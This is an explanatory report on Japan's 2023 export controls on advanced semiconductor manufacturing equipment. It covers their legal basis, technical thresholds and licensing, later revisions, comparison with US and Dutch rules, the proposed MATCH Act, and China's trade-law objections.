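# Japan's July 2023 export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment

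## What the Japanese rule controls and how licensing works

Since 23 July 2023, companies have needed a licence from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to export any of 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment. METI published a draft of the rule on 31 March 2023, took public comments until 29 April and promulgated the final text on 23 May, two months before it took effect. The rule followed American restrictions of October 2022 on sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China, and much of the press took it to be aimed at China as well. The text names no country. *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an English translation from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the controls apply regardless of destination.

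The Japanese list includes equipment for six chipmaking operations: deposition, lithography, etching, cleaning, annealing and inspection. A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and a factory repeats these operations hundreds of times to build it. Deposition adds a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon. Lithography prints a pattern over the film. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive resist, shines light onto it through a mask that carries the circuit design, and develops the resist like a photograph. Etching removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Cleaning removes residue, annealing heats the wafer so that the new material settles and any gaps in it close, and inspection checks for defects.

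### The legal chain

The requirement comes from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 (FEFTA). Article 48 obliges exporters of certain goods to get the minister's permission, and Article 25 does the same for technology, including software and know-how. Two cabinet orders, rather than the Act itself, name the goods and technologies in broad terms, and a 1991 ministerial ordinance gives the technical descriptions that determine whether a particular machine is controlled. METI explains this structure in its *Outline of the Amendments* (2023).

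The 2023 change was made entirely in a ministerial ordinance, the lowest level of Japan's export control rules. The cabinet order on goods already had an entry for equipment that makes or tests semiconductors, so METI only had to add more machines to the ordinance under that entry, as three Tokyo lawyers, Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang (2023), explain in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. By their count, the number of listed categories of such equipment rose from 10 to 33. Parliament did not vote on the change because a minister can amend an ordinance alone.

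The ordinance already covered the know-how for designing or manufacturing anything in the relevant article, so adding the new tools to the list also brought that know-how under control. METI had to add separately only the software for using the tools. It also amended three notices on paperwork and bulk licences, and these notices, rather than the list, set different rules for shipments to China and the United States.

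### The 23 items

The table lists the items by process step, with thresholds as of July 2023 from METI's *Ordinance Partially Amending the Ministerial Ordinance Specifying Goods and Technologies* (2023). EUV is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind in commercial use.

| Step | Items | What the list covers, with sample thresholds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Chambers that remove polymer residue and copper oxide at 0.01 pascal or less; single-wafer wet cleaners that alter the surface before drying it | Preparing surfaces for the next film; keeping fine structures intact as they dry |
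| Deposition | 11 | Cobalt or tungsten filling with voids of 3 nm at most; insulator with a relative permittivity below 3.3 in gaps under 25 nm wide and over 50 nm deep | Wiring, contacts and the insulation between them |
| Annealing | 1 | Vacuum furnaces (0.01 pascal or less) that make copper, cobalt or tungsten flow | Closing voids and seams in the wiring |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines (0.25 × wavelength ÷ aperture of 45 or less); coating and developing machines for EUV resist; EUV pellicles and the machines that make them | Printing fine patterns; shielding EUV masks from dust |
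| Etching | 3 | Tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon; tools that cut trenches over 30 times deeper than wide and under 100 nm across | Three-dimensional transistors; deep, narrow holes in memory chips |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks or mask blanks (no numerical threshold) | Finding flaws that would repeat on every chip |

The number 23 is slightly misleading because one deposition item has ten sub-entries, each describing a different machine, and another item is a pellicle, a framed film that keeps particles off a mask. Five of the items (the pellicle, the machine that makes it, the resist coater, the mask-coating tool and the mask inspector) are useful mainly to someone with an EUV scanner. The scanner isn't among the 23 because the ordinance already covered any optical exposure machine with a light source below 193 nm.

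The thresholds also differ in what they specify. Some specify hardware that an inspector could check on the factory floor. One kind of dry etcher, for instance, is on the list if it has a pulsed radio-frequency power supply, a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated zones. Others specify a result, such as the size of the voids left in a metal filling, that depends partly on how the customer runs the machine. A third kind specifies only a purpose. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls, pressed METI on this third kind during the comment period. In its *Opinion on the Addition of 23 Controlled Items* (2023), it asked whether the list covered a resist coater that handles both EUV and older resists, and what specification "electroplating" of cobalt had to meet.

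METI answered some questions of this sort by defining terms in the final notice. An etcher's selectivity for silicon-germanium over silicon has to be measured on material with at least 30 percent germanium, and "surface modification" in the wet-cleaning item means silylation, a chemical treatment of the surface.

### The lithography test

The item that gets the most attention is the one on exposure machines, and it comes down to a single formula:

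0.25 × wavelength (in nanometres) ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light a lens can work with. A wider cone lets the machine print finer detail. Numerical aperture can't exceed 1 in air, however good the lens is. Immersion machines get past that limit by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

An immersion machine with 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35 gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7, well under 45, so the rule covers it. A dry machine with the same light and an aperture of 0.93 gives 51.9 and is not covered. The result equals 45 at an aperture of 48.25 ÷ 45, or about 1.07. No dry machine can reach that aperture, so the formula separates dry from immersion lithography at this wavelength even though it has no term for immersion.

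METI did this by adding a test with the same form as an existing one, but with 0.25 in place of 0.35. The older test remains in the ordinance, but the same immersion machine scores 50.0 under it and is not controlled. To be controlled under that test, the machine would need a numerical aperture of about 1.5, which is higher than immersion in water allows.

Since 8 September 2024, a machine that meets the formula has been controlled only if its overlay error is also 2.4 nm or less. METI added this condition in its *Amendments to the Ordinances on Security Export Control* (2024). Overlay is how accurately the machine places a new pattern on top of the one below, when the same machine has printed both. It matters because a factory can make features finer than a single exposure allows by splitting one layer into several exposures, but only if they line up. An immersion machine with an aperture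 of 1.35 and an overlay of 2 nm is therefore still on the list, while one with the same lens and an overlay of 3 nm no longer is. CISTEC had suggested an overlay limit in April 2023, about fifteen months before METI adopted one, arguing that Japan would eventually need other states to agree to the item.

### One machine, two customers

A Japanese maker needs a licence to sell the first of those machines, the one with 2 nm overlay, whether the buyer is a chip factory in Arizona or one in Shanghai. The two licences differ in how much they cover and in who has to review the sale.

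By default, Japanese law requires exporters to apply for an individual licence for each export. Exporters with a decent compliance record can get bulk licences instead, and Nakagawa and colleagues describe three relevant types. A general bulk licence covers repeated exports of less sensitive goods to a short list of trusted states. A special general bulk licence covers more destinations but requires the exporter to run an internal compliance programme. A specific bulk licence covers repeated exports to one customer with whom the exporter has a continuing business relationship.

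The destination's group determines which licences an exporter can use. The group names are unhelpful because they follow the old Japanese alphabet. The table follows METI's *Partial Amendment of "Operation of the Export Trade Control Order"* (2023), the final notice, which kept the draft's arrangement.

| Group | Examples | Bulk licences for the tool and the software to run it | Bulk licences for design and production technology |
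|---|---|---|---|
| i-1 | United States, Netherlands, Britain | General or special general | Specific |
| to-2, leaving out to-3 | Taiwan, Singapore, India | Special general | Specific |
| to-3 | China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Vietnam, Israel | Specific | Specific |
| chi | North Korea, Russia | None | None |

An equipment maker with a general bulk licence can ship to Arizona without a new application. Otherwise, it applies for an individual licence at a regional METI bureau.

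Neither of the two broader licences is available for Shanghai. If the factory is an established customer, the maker can ask METI for a specific bulk licence to cover that relationship. Otherwise it must apply for an individual licence for each machine, with a different set of documents. These applications go to METI's headquarters in Tokyo, which decides based on whether the machine might end up in military use. When the minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced the draft, he said that the measure was not an embargo and that METI could approve exports where it saw no such risk. CISTEC recorded his remarks in its *Outline of the Draft Ordinance Adding 23 Items* (2023).

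Nishimura also said that about 160 countries, including China, would fall outside the bulk licences and need individual ones. This is a simplification, because the notice still allows the specific bulk licence for exports to China. Press accounts usually cited the "42 countries" with easier terms instead, but didn't always agree on which countries they were. CISTEC identifies them as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement (the agreement under which some 40 states coordinate export controls), excluding Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. METI's own country list supports this. It leaves 55 destinations outside group to-3, but 13 of them, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, don't qualify for the easier licences either, which leaves 42.

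METI created group to-3 in an earlier *Partial Amendment* of the same notice (2022), dated 6 October 2022, one day before the American restrictions came out. It did so to tighten licensing for one kind of machine, which writes circuits directly onto the wafer with an electron beam. In 2023 METI applied the same group to the 23 new items. The group is very large and includes Iceland, Brazil and most of Africa. Exports to Iceland therefore fall under the same licence tier as exports to China, although METI presumably asks different questions about the customer.

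For design and production technology, the specific bulk licence is the only bulk licence available for any destination (see the table's last column). A toolmaker can therefore ship a finished machine to Arizona under easier terms than it can send the drawings for that machine.

### How the list has changed since

The overlay condition was part of the September 2024 revision, which METI said was needed because other countries had changed their own controls and Japanese firms needed a level playing field. The revision loosened the lithography controls but tightened several deposition items. METI added cobalt plating that works without an electric current and lowered a temperature threshold for one kind of atomic-layer tool from 45 to 30 degrees. It also replaced the 50 nm minimum depth in the insulator item with a requirement that the gap be at least as deep as it is wide, so a 24 nm gap now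 counts from a depth of 24 nm.

The same revision added new entries, only one of which covers chip equipment. It applies to scanning electron microscopes for imaging finished chips, including models that can help reconstruct a chip's design. The other entries cover quantum computers, chips that run at 4.5 kelvin or colder, and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side.

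The May 2025 changes were much bigger. In METI's *Security Export Control Amendments (Important and Emerging Items)* (2025), in force from 28 May, ten further tool entries follow the original 23:

- ion implanters for plasma doping
- equipment that upgrades immersion lithography machines
- imprint lithography machines, which press a pattern into the wafer's coating, with an overlay of 4 nm or less
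- more etching tools, among them some for the vertical connections that run through a chip
- tools that reshape or trim patterns made with EUV
- more deposition tools
- annealing tools that heat a wafer above 1,000 degrees for less than two milliseconds
- cleaners that use supercritical carbon dioxide or sublimation drying
- inspection machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers
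- instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm

The 2024 revision removed immersion machines with poor overlay from the list, so a buyer could in principle import one freely and improve it later. The upgrade entry addresses this gap by covering equipment that would bring such a machine within both limits. It also mentions equipment that raises a listed machine's output by as little as one percent. The wafer-inspection entry has the same numbers as an entry in the American regulations. CISTEC (2026) prints the American entry beside it for reference but warns that the two may not match exactly.

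METI also broadened some of the original items and narrowed others. The dry etcher described above now needs only ten heated zones to fall under the rule, and its gas valve can take up to 500 milliseconds. A tool for carbon masks now has to deposit a film more than 2 micrometres thick, up from 100 nm.

The list also covered advanced processors for the first time. A chip is controlled if it exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and has a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. METI gives the example of a chip with two processing units, each doing 200 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400, which is above the 6,000 threshold.

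These are all list controls, which apply to a machine based on its specification. A tool that meets no description on the list, like the dry machine with its score of 51.9, can still need a licence under the catch-all control, which depends on who will use the tool and for what. METI's reform of the catch-all control took effect on 9 October 2025. According to CISTEC's summary in *Public Comment Opens on Regular List Amendments* (2025), the draft reform had two main aims, which were to tighten checks against use in conventional weapons and to stop diversion through friendly states. A METI question-and-answer sheet (2025) states that exports to 27 of those states, including the United States and the Netherlands, remain outside the catch-all control unless METI has sent the exporter a notice.

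The reform's effect on chipmaking tools is unclear. CISTEC (2025) reproduced a public comment from an exporter who understood that METI had excluded semiconductor manufacturing and inspection equipment from the goods covered, and asked whether a robot arm inside such a machine was also excluded. If the exporter was right, a sale of the dry machine to Shanghai needs a licence only on the older grounds, which are a link to weapons of mass destruction or a notice from METI.

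Another round of list amendments took effect on 14 February 2026. METI gave three months' notice instead of the usual two, which CISTEC guesses in its *Regular List Amendments of Fiscal 2025* (2025) was to spare exporters a deadline over the New Year holiday. The immersion test is unchanged, with figures of 45 and 2.4 nm still listed in CISTEC's April guide, *Lithography Equipment* (2026). The upgrade entry, however, has become broader. METI's May 2025 text covered equipment only if it improved both precision and output, but by April 2026 improving either one was enough.

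## The Japanese and American cases for the controls, and how the three countries' rules differ

The Japanese rule starts from a list of machines. The American rule, which came nine months earlier, starts from the chips that Washington doesn't want Chinese companies to make. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department set thresholds for three kinds of chip:

- processors and other logic chips with FinFET transistors (the channel stands up from the wafer like a fin) or anything newer, which in practice means nodes of 16 nm and below
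- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm and below
- NAND, the memory in storage drives, with 128 layers or more

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explained in early 2023 that the thresholds apply differently to different tools. Eleven types of tool, all for deposition, are useful only for chips past the thresholds, and American companies need a licence to sell them to any factory in China. Most other tools can make both old and new chips, so whether a sale needs a licence depends on which chips the factory makes. In 2022, SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, made 14 nm chips at some plants and 28 nm and 55 nm chips at others. An American company could sell an ordinary etcher to a 28 nm plant without a licence, but needed one to sell the same etcher to a 14 nm plant.

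The U.S. Commerce Department reviews export license applications for Chinese-owned factories under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless there is a special reason to approve. It reviews applications case by case for factories in China that belong to companies from trusted countries.

The October 2022 rule also requires US citizens and companies to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if every machine and part involved is foreign. Japan has no equivalent requirement and no test based on what the factory makes, so the dry lithography machine described earlier is not on METI's list whichever SMIC plant it goes to.

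### Why Washington needed Japan and the Netherlands

One American worry was backfilling, in which Japanese and Dutch companies would sell China what American ones no longer could. These companies had mostly stayed out of the niches that American toolmakers dominate, because a competing product would cost billions to develop and might win only a small share of the market. An American withdrawal from China would make such products more worthwhile to develop. CSIS thought China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The incentive it describes is credible, though it doesn't show how it arrived at either figure.

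Lithography was a different problem because American companies supplied hardly any of the equipment. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the world market for the machines that expose wafers. In 2021, a commission on AI and national security advised the US government to seek a common policy with the Netherlands and Japan, under which all three countries would presumptively deny licenses to export EUV and immersion machines to China.

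The three governments reached some kind of agreement in late January 2023 but didn't publish it. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the governments still had details to settle. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed two elements: Japan and the Netherlands would restrict advanced lithography exports to China, and they would prevent backfilling.

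CSIS inferred that the agreement had to go beyond the Wassenaar list, which covered EUV machines but not immersion ones, and that the new controls would most likely start at immersion machines. Japan and the Netherlands both later listed those machines. CSIS also expected the two countries to treat Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories differently, as the United States does. Japan's published rule makes no such distinction, although METI could still make one when it reviews an application.

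### Tokyo's case

When Nishimura announced the draft rule, he said its purpose was to prevent military use. He said that advanced chips in military hands could threaten international peace and security, and that Japan had a responsibility as a country with very competitive toolmakers. He described the new items as a supplement to the Wassenaar Arrangement and said Japan would also work to get them onto the Wassenaar list. The Japanese government has never presented the rule as its part of a bargain.

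When a reporter asked whether the measure was aimed at China, Nishimura answered that it applied to all regions and did not target any particular country, according to CISTEC's record. He said Japan had exchanged views with the United States and the Netherlands but was adopting the controls it considered necessary, not conforming to the American rule. He also said companies expected only a limited effect.

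The list's contents give this account some support. CISTEC compared the deposition items with the American list of October 2022. One Japanese item, with ten sub-entries, covered over 95 percent of the American entry. The other ten deposition items had no counterpart in that entry. So Japan closed the backfilling gap almost completely, as the Americans wanted, and also controlled much that the Americans had not yet listed. CISTEC also traces the policy to a METI advisory committee that called for cooperation among like-minded countries in June 2021, more than a year before the American rule.

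The neutral wording is harder to assess. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document rules out measures directed against any state or group of states, so a rule meant to supplement Wassenaar can hardly name China. But the plan to add the items to the Wassenaar list had little chance of success, because additions need consensus and Russia is a member. Although the rule is neutral in law, China was very likely the main concern, given what CSIS's sources said about the January talks.

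On 14 February 2023, six weeks before the announcement, a journalist had challenged Nishimura more sharply, asking why Japan would join another American strategy at its own expense. The journalist pointed out that China was the largest overseas market for Japanese chipmaking equipment, with 33 percent of total sales in fiscal 2021. The journalist also blamed the US-Japan semiconductor agreement of the 1980s, a pact on chip prices and foreign access to the Japanese market, for crushing Japan's chip industry, which had been the world's strongest.

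Nishimura's answer, in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), was mostly about industrial policy. He said Japan's share of the chip market had fallen from 50 percent to about 10, partly because companies had developed everything in-house, with scattered staff and too little investment. He conceded some of the historical point, saying the government had held back from supporting large investments because of American hostility to Japanese industrial policy. His remedy was more cooperation with the United States and Europe, along with 1.3 trillion yen of support measures and investment in Rapidus, a new company formed to make the most advanced chips.

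He said that Japan had not decided anything on export controls. He also said that companies had reported no significant direct impact, but he was talking about the effect of the American rule, and the journalist had asked about a Japanese one. He never really dealt with the 33 percent.

### Where the three sets of rules differ

American officials valued allied controls because U.S. controls would be less effective without them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that when she set a rule she had to make sure China couldn't buy the same thing from Japan, South Korea or Europe. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, call the Japanese and Dutch lists a legitimate breakthrough but argue they are much weaker than the American system.

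The table compares the three countries' rules. The Entity List is the American list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022; major expansions in October 2023 and December 2024 | July 2023; expansions in September 2024 and May 2025 | September 2023; expansions in September 2024 and April 2025 |
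| Tools on the first list | 11 types, all for deposition | 23 types across six process steps | Immersion lithography, EUV pellicles and some deposition tools |
| Countries covered | China; since 2023 also other states under a US arms embargo | All, with easier terms for 42 | All outside the EU |
| Licence policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case, looking for military use | Case by case |
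| Named companies | Entity List, including Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura | A list for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses only | None, apart from sanctions |
| Services by nationals | Licence for any support to advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Components | Licence for parts going to advanced factories or to Chinese toolmakers | Only what the list describes, such as upgrades for immersion machines | Reported licence requirement for ASML's spare parts |
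| Reach abroad | Many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology | None comparable | None comparable |

Kevin Wolf, a former senior official for export controls at the Commerce Department, identified three of these gaps in Senate testimony in February 2023, before either ally had published its rule. Japan and the Netherlands would not restrict their citizens' support for advanced chip production in China, impose controls on named companies like those of the Entity List, or specifically control what was supplied for making chipmaking tools in China. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore keep selling things that their American competitors could not.

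His prediction has held up well for Japan. METI has since lengthened its list, but unless there is a link to weapons, Japanese engineers can still travel to help Chinese factories with unlisted machines, and Japanese suppliers can still sell unlisted valves or pumps to Chinese toolmakers. The Dutch case is less clear. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply parts for them, so it may have narrowed the servicing gap without announcing a general rule.

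Licence policy matters at least as much as any of Wolf's three points, because two countries can list the same machine and one can refuse nearly every application while the other approves most. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. Outsiders can't easily check how a government reviews applications, since it doesn't have to publish this. CSIS had warned that the Dutch might move to a presumption of denial without announcing it.

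### Which immersion machines each country covers

Japan's first rule on immersion lithography was the strictest of the three countries'. The American list of October 2022 had no immersion machines, and Japan listed all of them in July 2023. The Dutch rule that followed in September covered only machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less, which meant ASML's newer models.

The United States then set its limit at 2.4 nm in the October 2023 update. It also claimed jurisdiction over Dutch machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nm bound for an advanced Chinese factory. The Netherlands moved its limit to 2.4 nm on 7 September 2024. Japan's narrower version, with the same 2.4 nm limit, took effect the next day.

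All three countries now use the same threshold for immersion scanners. The timing doesn't fit well with Nishimura's description of each country making its own judgement, although METI was open about the connection. Their remaining differences are in how they review licences and how they treat parts, services and particular customers.

### Missing powers or political choice

Some of the gaps exist because Japan lacks a legal power, most clearly the power to control goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can control goods made in other countries with American technology. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip. The definition includes chips made on American machines, so it covers practically every chip, as Allen and Goldston point out. The United States exempted sales from Japan and the Netherlands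 but not from South Korea, which could earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

Japan has no equivalent, and an earlier export restriction suggests that this matters. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms responded by legally moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which defeated much of the restriction's purpose.

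The American and Japanese rules on services differ mainly because the two governments interpret similar powers differently. American controls on services traditionally applied to weapons of mass destruction, as Japan's still do. In October 2022 the Commerce Department decided that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" support for such weapons. Japan has not made that judgement. It could try, though the argument is weak for a factory that makes phone processors.

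Japan already keeps a list of named foreign end users, but its criteria concern weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, so a chipmaker would not be listed merely for being advanced. Controlling components is simpler because METI can list them by ministerial ordinance, as it did with immersion upgrades in 2025. A tougher licence policy would probably need no new law either, because METI already decides each application.

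So a good part of the difference is political. Allen and Goldston reach much the same conclusion, but leave open whether to blame weak will among the allies or poor American diplomacy. A third possibility is that the two governments want different things. Nishimura's stated test was whether a particular machine might end up in military use. Raimondo stated a broader aim in a December 2023 speech about China's AI industry: "No way are we going to let them catch up." A presumption of denial suits her aim, but if the aim is only to prevent military use, it would turn away many customers whom METI has no reason to suspect.

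### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to force the issue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allied countries that make chipmaking tools 150 days to match American controls. As introduced, it would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and the factories that the Act covers.
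2. They negotiate with the allies, who must adopt countrywide controls on the tools and refuse licences for sales and servicing at the listed factories.
3. At 150 days they either certify to Congress that every ally has done this or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. For any ally that has not complied, the United States applies its own controls to that country's exports. It can do so directly or by restricting the American components inside the tools.

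The bill addresses each of the gaps Wolf identified. Its definition of servicing covers repair, calibration, training, software updates and remote advice, and the original text called for a policy of denial for all servicing at covered factories. Those factories include any owned by Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, whatever they produce. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China.

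It would also cover all immersion machines "regardless of overlay". The scanner with a 3 nm overlay, which Japan took off its list in 2024, would need a licence again and presumably not get one.

The 150-day deadline is tight for Tokyo, but METI could lengthen its list in that time, since the 2023 rule took 114 days from the published draft to entry into force. A new statute on services or named companies would be much harder to pass by then. The bill accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", which might let Japan comply by refusing licences, without naming China in law. But Japan would then have to abandon the case-by-case review that Nishimura promised.

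The loudest objections have come from Europe. The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, where the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that existing European controls worked and that there was "no leakage" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). That may be true of listed machines, but the bill's sponsors are mostly worried about what the European and Japanese lists leave out.

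ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Zeiss, which supplies ASML, warned of supply chain disruption. JPMorgan estimated that the MATCH Act, a US bill, could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), which adds that Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same compliance pressure. These companies have an obvious interest in the outcome, as do the American toolmakers that would like their competitors to face the same limits.

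By July 2026, some members of Congress were trying to add the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the Dutch government has concentrated on getting the MATCH Act removed from it.

It had not succeeded by early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed when he agreed to include all three measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators had softened the servicing ban, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China. As of 5 December the bill was not yet law, but Congress expected to vote on the defence act before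 its year-end break. If the president signs it by 31 December with the deadline unchanged, Japan will have until about the end of May 2027.

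## China's objections and countermeasures

China's first public response, on 31 March 2023, the day METI published the draft, was mild. When Reuters asked about the plan, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that markets and companies' choices had shaped the chip supply chain, and that to "politicize, instrumentalize and weaponize" trade and technology would "eventually backfire". Her answer mentioned neither Japan nor the United States (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on March 31, 2023*, 2023).

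China took a harder tone on 2 April, when Foreign Minister Qin Gang urged his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, who was visiting Beijing, not to support the United States on chip restrictions (Hashmi, 2023, *Chinese Foreign Minister Urges Japan Not To Support US*). On 3 April, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had protested formally at various levels, and she reminded Japan of its assurances that it would not "cut China out". She said China would "act firmly in response rather than sit idly by" if Japan seriously undermined China's interests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on April 3, 2023*).

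China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) made its main statement on 23 May, when METI promulgated the final rule. It called the rule "an abuse of export control measures" that went against free trade principles and would damage companies in both countries. It also reserved the right to respond, according to Xinhua's *China opposes Japan's export control measures for semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Three days later, the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, told Nishimura much the same at a trade meeting in Detroit. Oman Observer's *China urges Japan to halt export restrictions on chips* (2023) quotes the ministry as calling the controls a "wrongdoing" that "seriously violated" international rules.

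### Security, industry and Washington's role

These statements run several complaints together, and some are much stronger than others.

Global Times' *Japan's export control measures on semiconductor equipment violate WTO rules* (2023), an opinion piece by a researcher at the China Institute for WTO Studies in Beijing, makes the fullest case that Japan is abusing the idea of national security. He concedes that states may control weapons and related goods, as Western governments did through the COCOM committee during the Cold War and have since done through the Wassenaar Arrangement. But he argues that those bodies dealt with military security and that nobody used them to gain an advantage in industrial competition. He regards selling chipmaking tools to China as ordinary commerce because China needs chips for cars and consumer electronics.

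Japan says it checks for military use and will approve exports where it finds no such risk. This differs from the American policy of presumptive denial, a distinction that China's argument tends to omit. But the tools are general-purpose, and a factory that makes phone processors could use the same machines to make a military chip. A government worried about that possibility can refuse almost any sale to an advanced factory on military grounds. How restrictive Japan's test is therefore depends on METI's individual decisions.

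Mao cited trade figures when discussing harm to industry. China imported close to $600 billion of integrated circuits a year, bought more than $10 billion a year from Japan's semiconductor sector, and took a quarter of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment. (The Global Times piece puts the last figure at about 30 percent for 2022.) Mao didn't estimate how much of this trade the rule would stop, and neither did MOFCOM in May. Nishimura replied that companies expected a limited effect. MOFCOM said some Japanese companies and industry groups had also voiced concern, but it described their concern as being about future uncertainty.

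The complaint that Japan was serving American interests is partly right. The January 2023 talks took place, Washington wanted the controls, and Japan later adopted the exact American and Dutch figure for its immersion threshold. But the list supports Nishimura's reply that Japan adopted only what it judged necessary. Most of the deposition items had no counterpart in the American entry they supplemented, and a country that was only following instructions would probably have written a shorter list.

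### Does the rule break trade law?

A tribunal could in principle settle only one of China's objections, the complaint under trade law. The relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers.

Article XI of the GATT forbids members to restrict exports except through duties and similar charges, and it expressly covers export licences. JIIA (2024), a Tokyo foreign-policy institute, concludes that the American chip controls probably breach this article. A measure that limits the flow of exports counts as a restriction even if it isn't compulsory, as a GATT panel found in 1988 when it ruled against Japan's informal guidance to chipmakers on export prices. METI's licence requirement is compulsory, and METI can refuse a licence, so the same reasoning very likely applies to the 2023 rule. Nishimura's remark that the rule is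 not an embargo doesn't help Japan's case much, since Article XI covers far more than embargoes.

Even this step is open to some doubt. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) calls the American case "a surprisingly close call" on both the basic prohibitions and the defence. In almost eighty years, no GATT or WTO body has found that an export control violated the basic obligations. Jaffe thinks governments have deliberately kept the question vague, perhaps to avoid examining one another's rights too closely where national security is involved.

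The next issue is whether the controls discriminate between countries. If a member gives an advantage to exports bound for one country, GATT Article I requires it to extend that advantage, immediately and unconditionally, to like exports bound for every other member. The rule covers export formalities as well as duties. Japan's first defence is that its list applies to all destinations.

That defence works for the list but not for the licences, because an exporter to Arizona can use the two broader bulk licences and an exporter shipping the same machine to Shanghai cannot. The fact that Iceland and Brazil are in China's group doesn't help Japan either. Under Article I, China has to show only that another country got better terms, not that Japan singled China out. On this reading, Iceland could bring the same complaint.

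Japan could reply that the easier terms reflect a lower risk of diversion, since most of the 42 countries run controls like its own. This is a sensible reason for the policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "unconditionally". Japan would probably do better to rely on the security exception.

### The security exception

Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in a few listed circumstances. The two relevant here are trade in arms or in other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, and a time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

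The United States holds that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. The first panel to rule on the article considered Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine after the 2014 crisis over Crimea. Russia won, but the panel held that the exception is not wholly self-judging, according to Kawase, a Japanese trade scholar. The Global Times author cites two later disputes, over American steel and aluminium tariffs and American labelling of goods from Hong Kong, to argue that economic security is not enough to justify using the exception.

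Japan would have had difficulty showing an emergency in 2023. Its foreign minister flew to Beijing the day after METI published the draft, and the two countries were trading billions of dollars' worth of the equipment in question. JIIA doubts that even relations between Washington and Beijing amounted to an emergency. Japan's relations with China have worsened considerably since then, partly because of China's own measures. A panel might therefore view a Japanese control adopted in 2026 more favorably than the one adopted in 2023.

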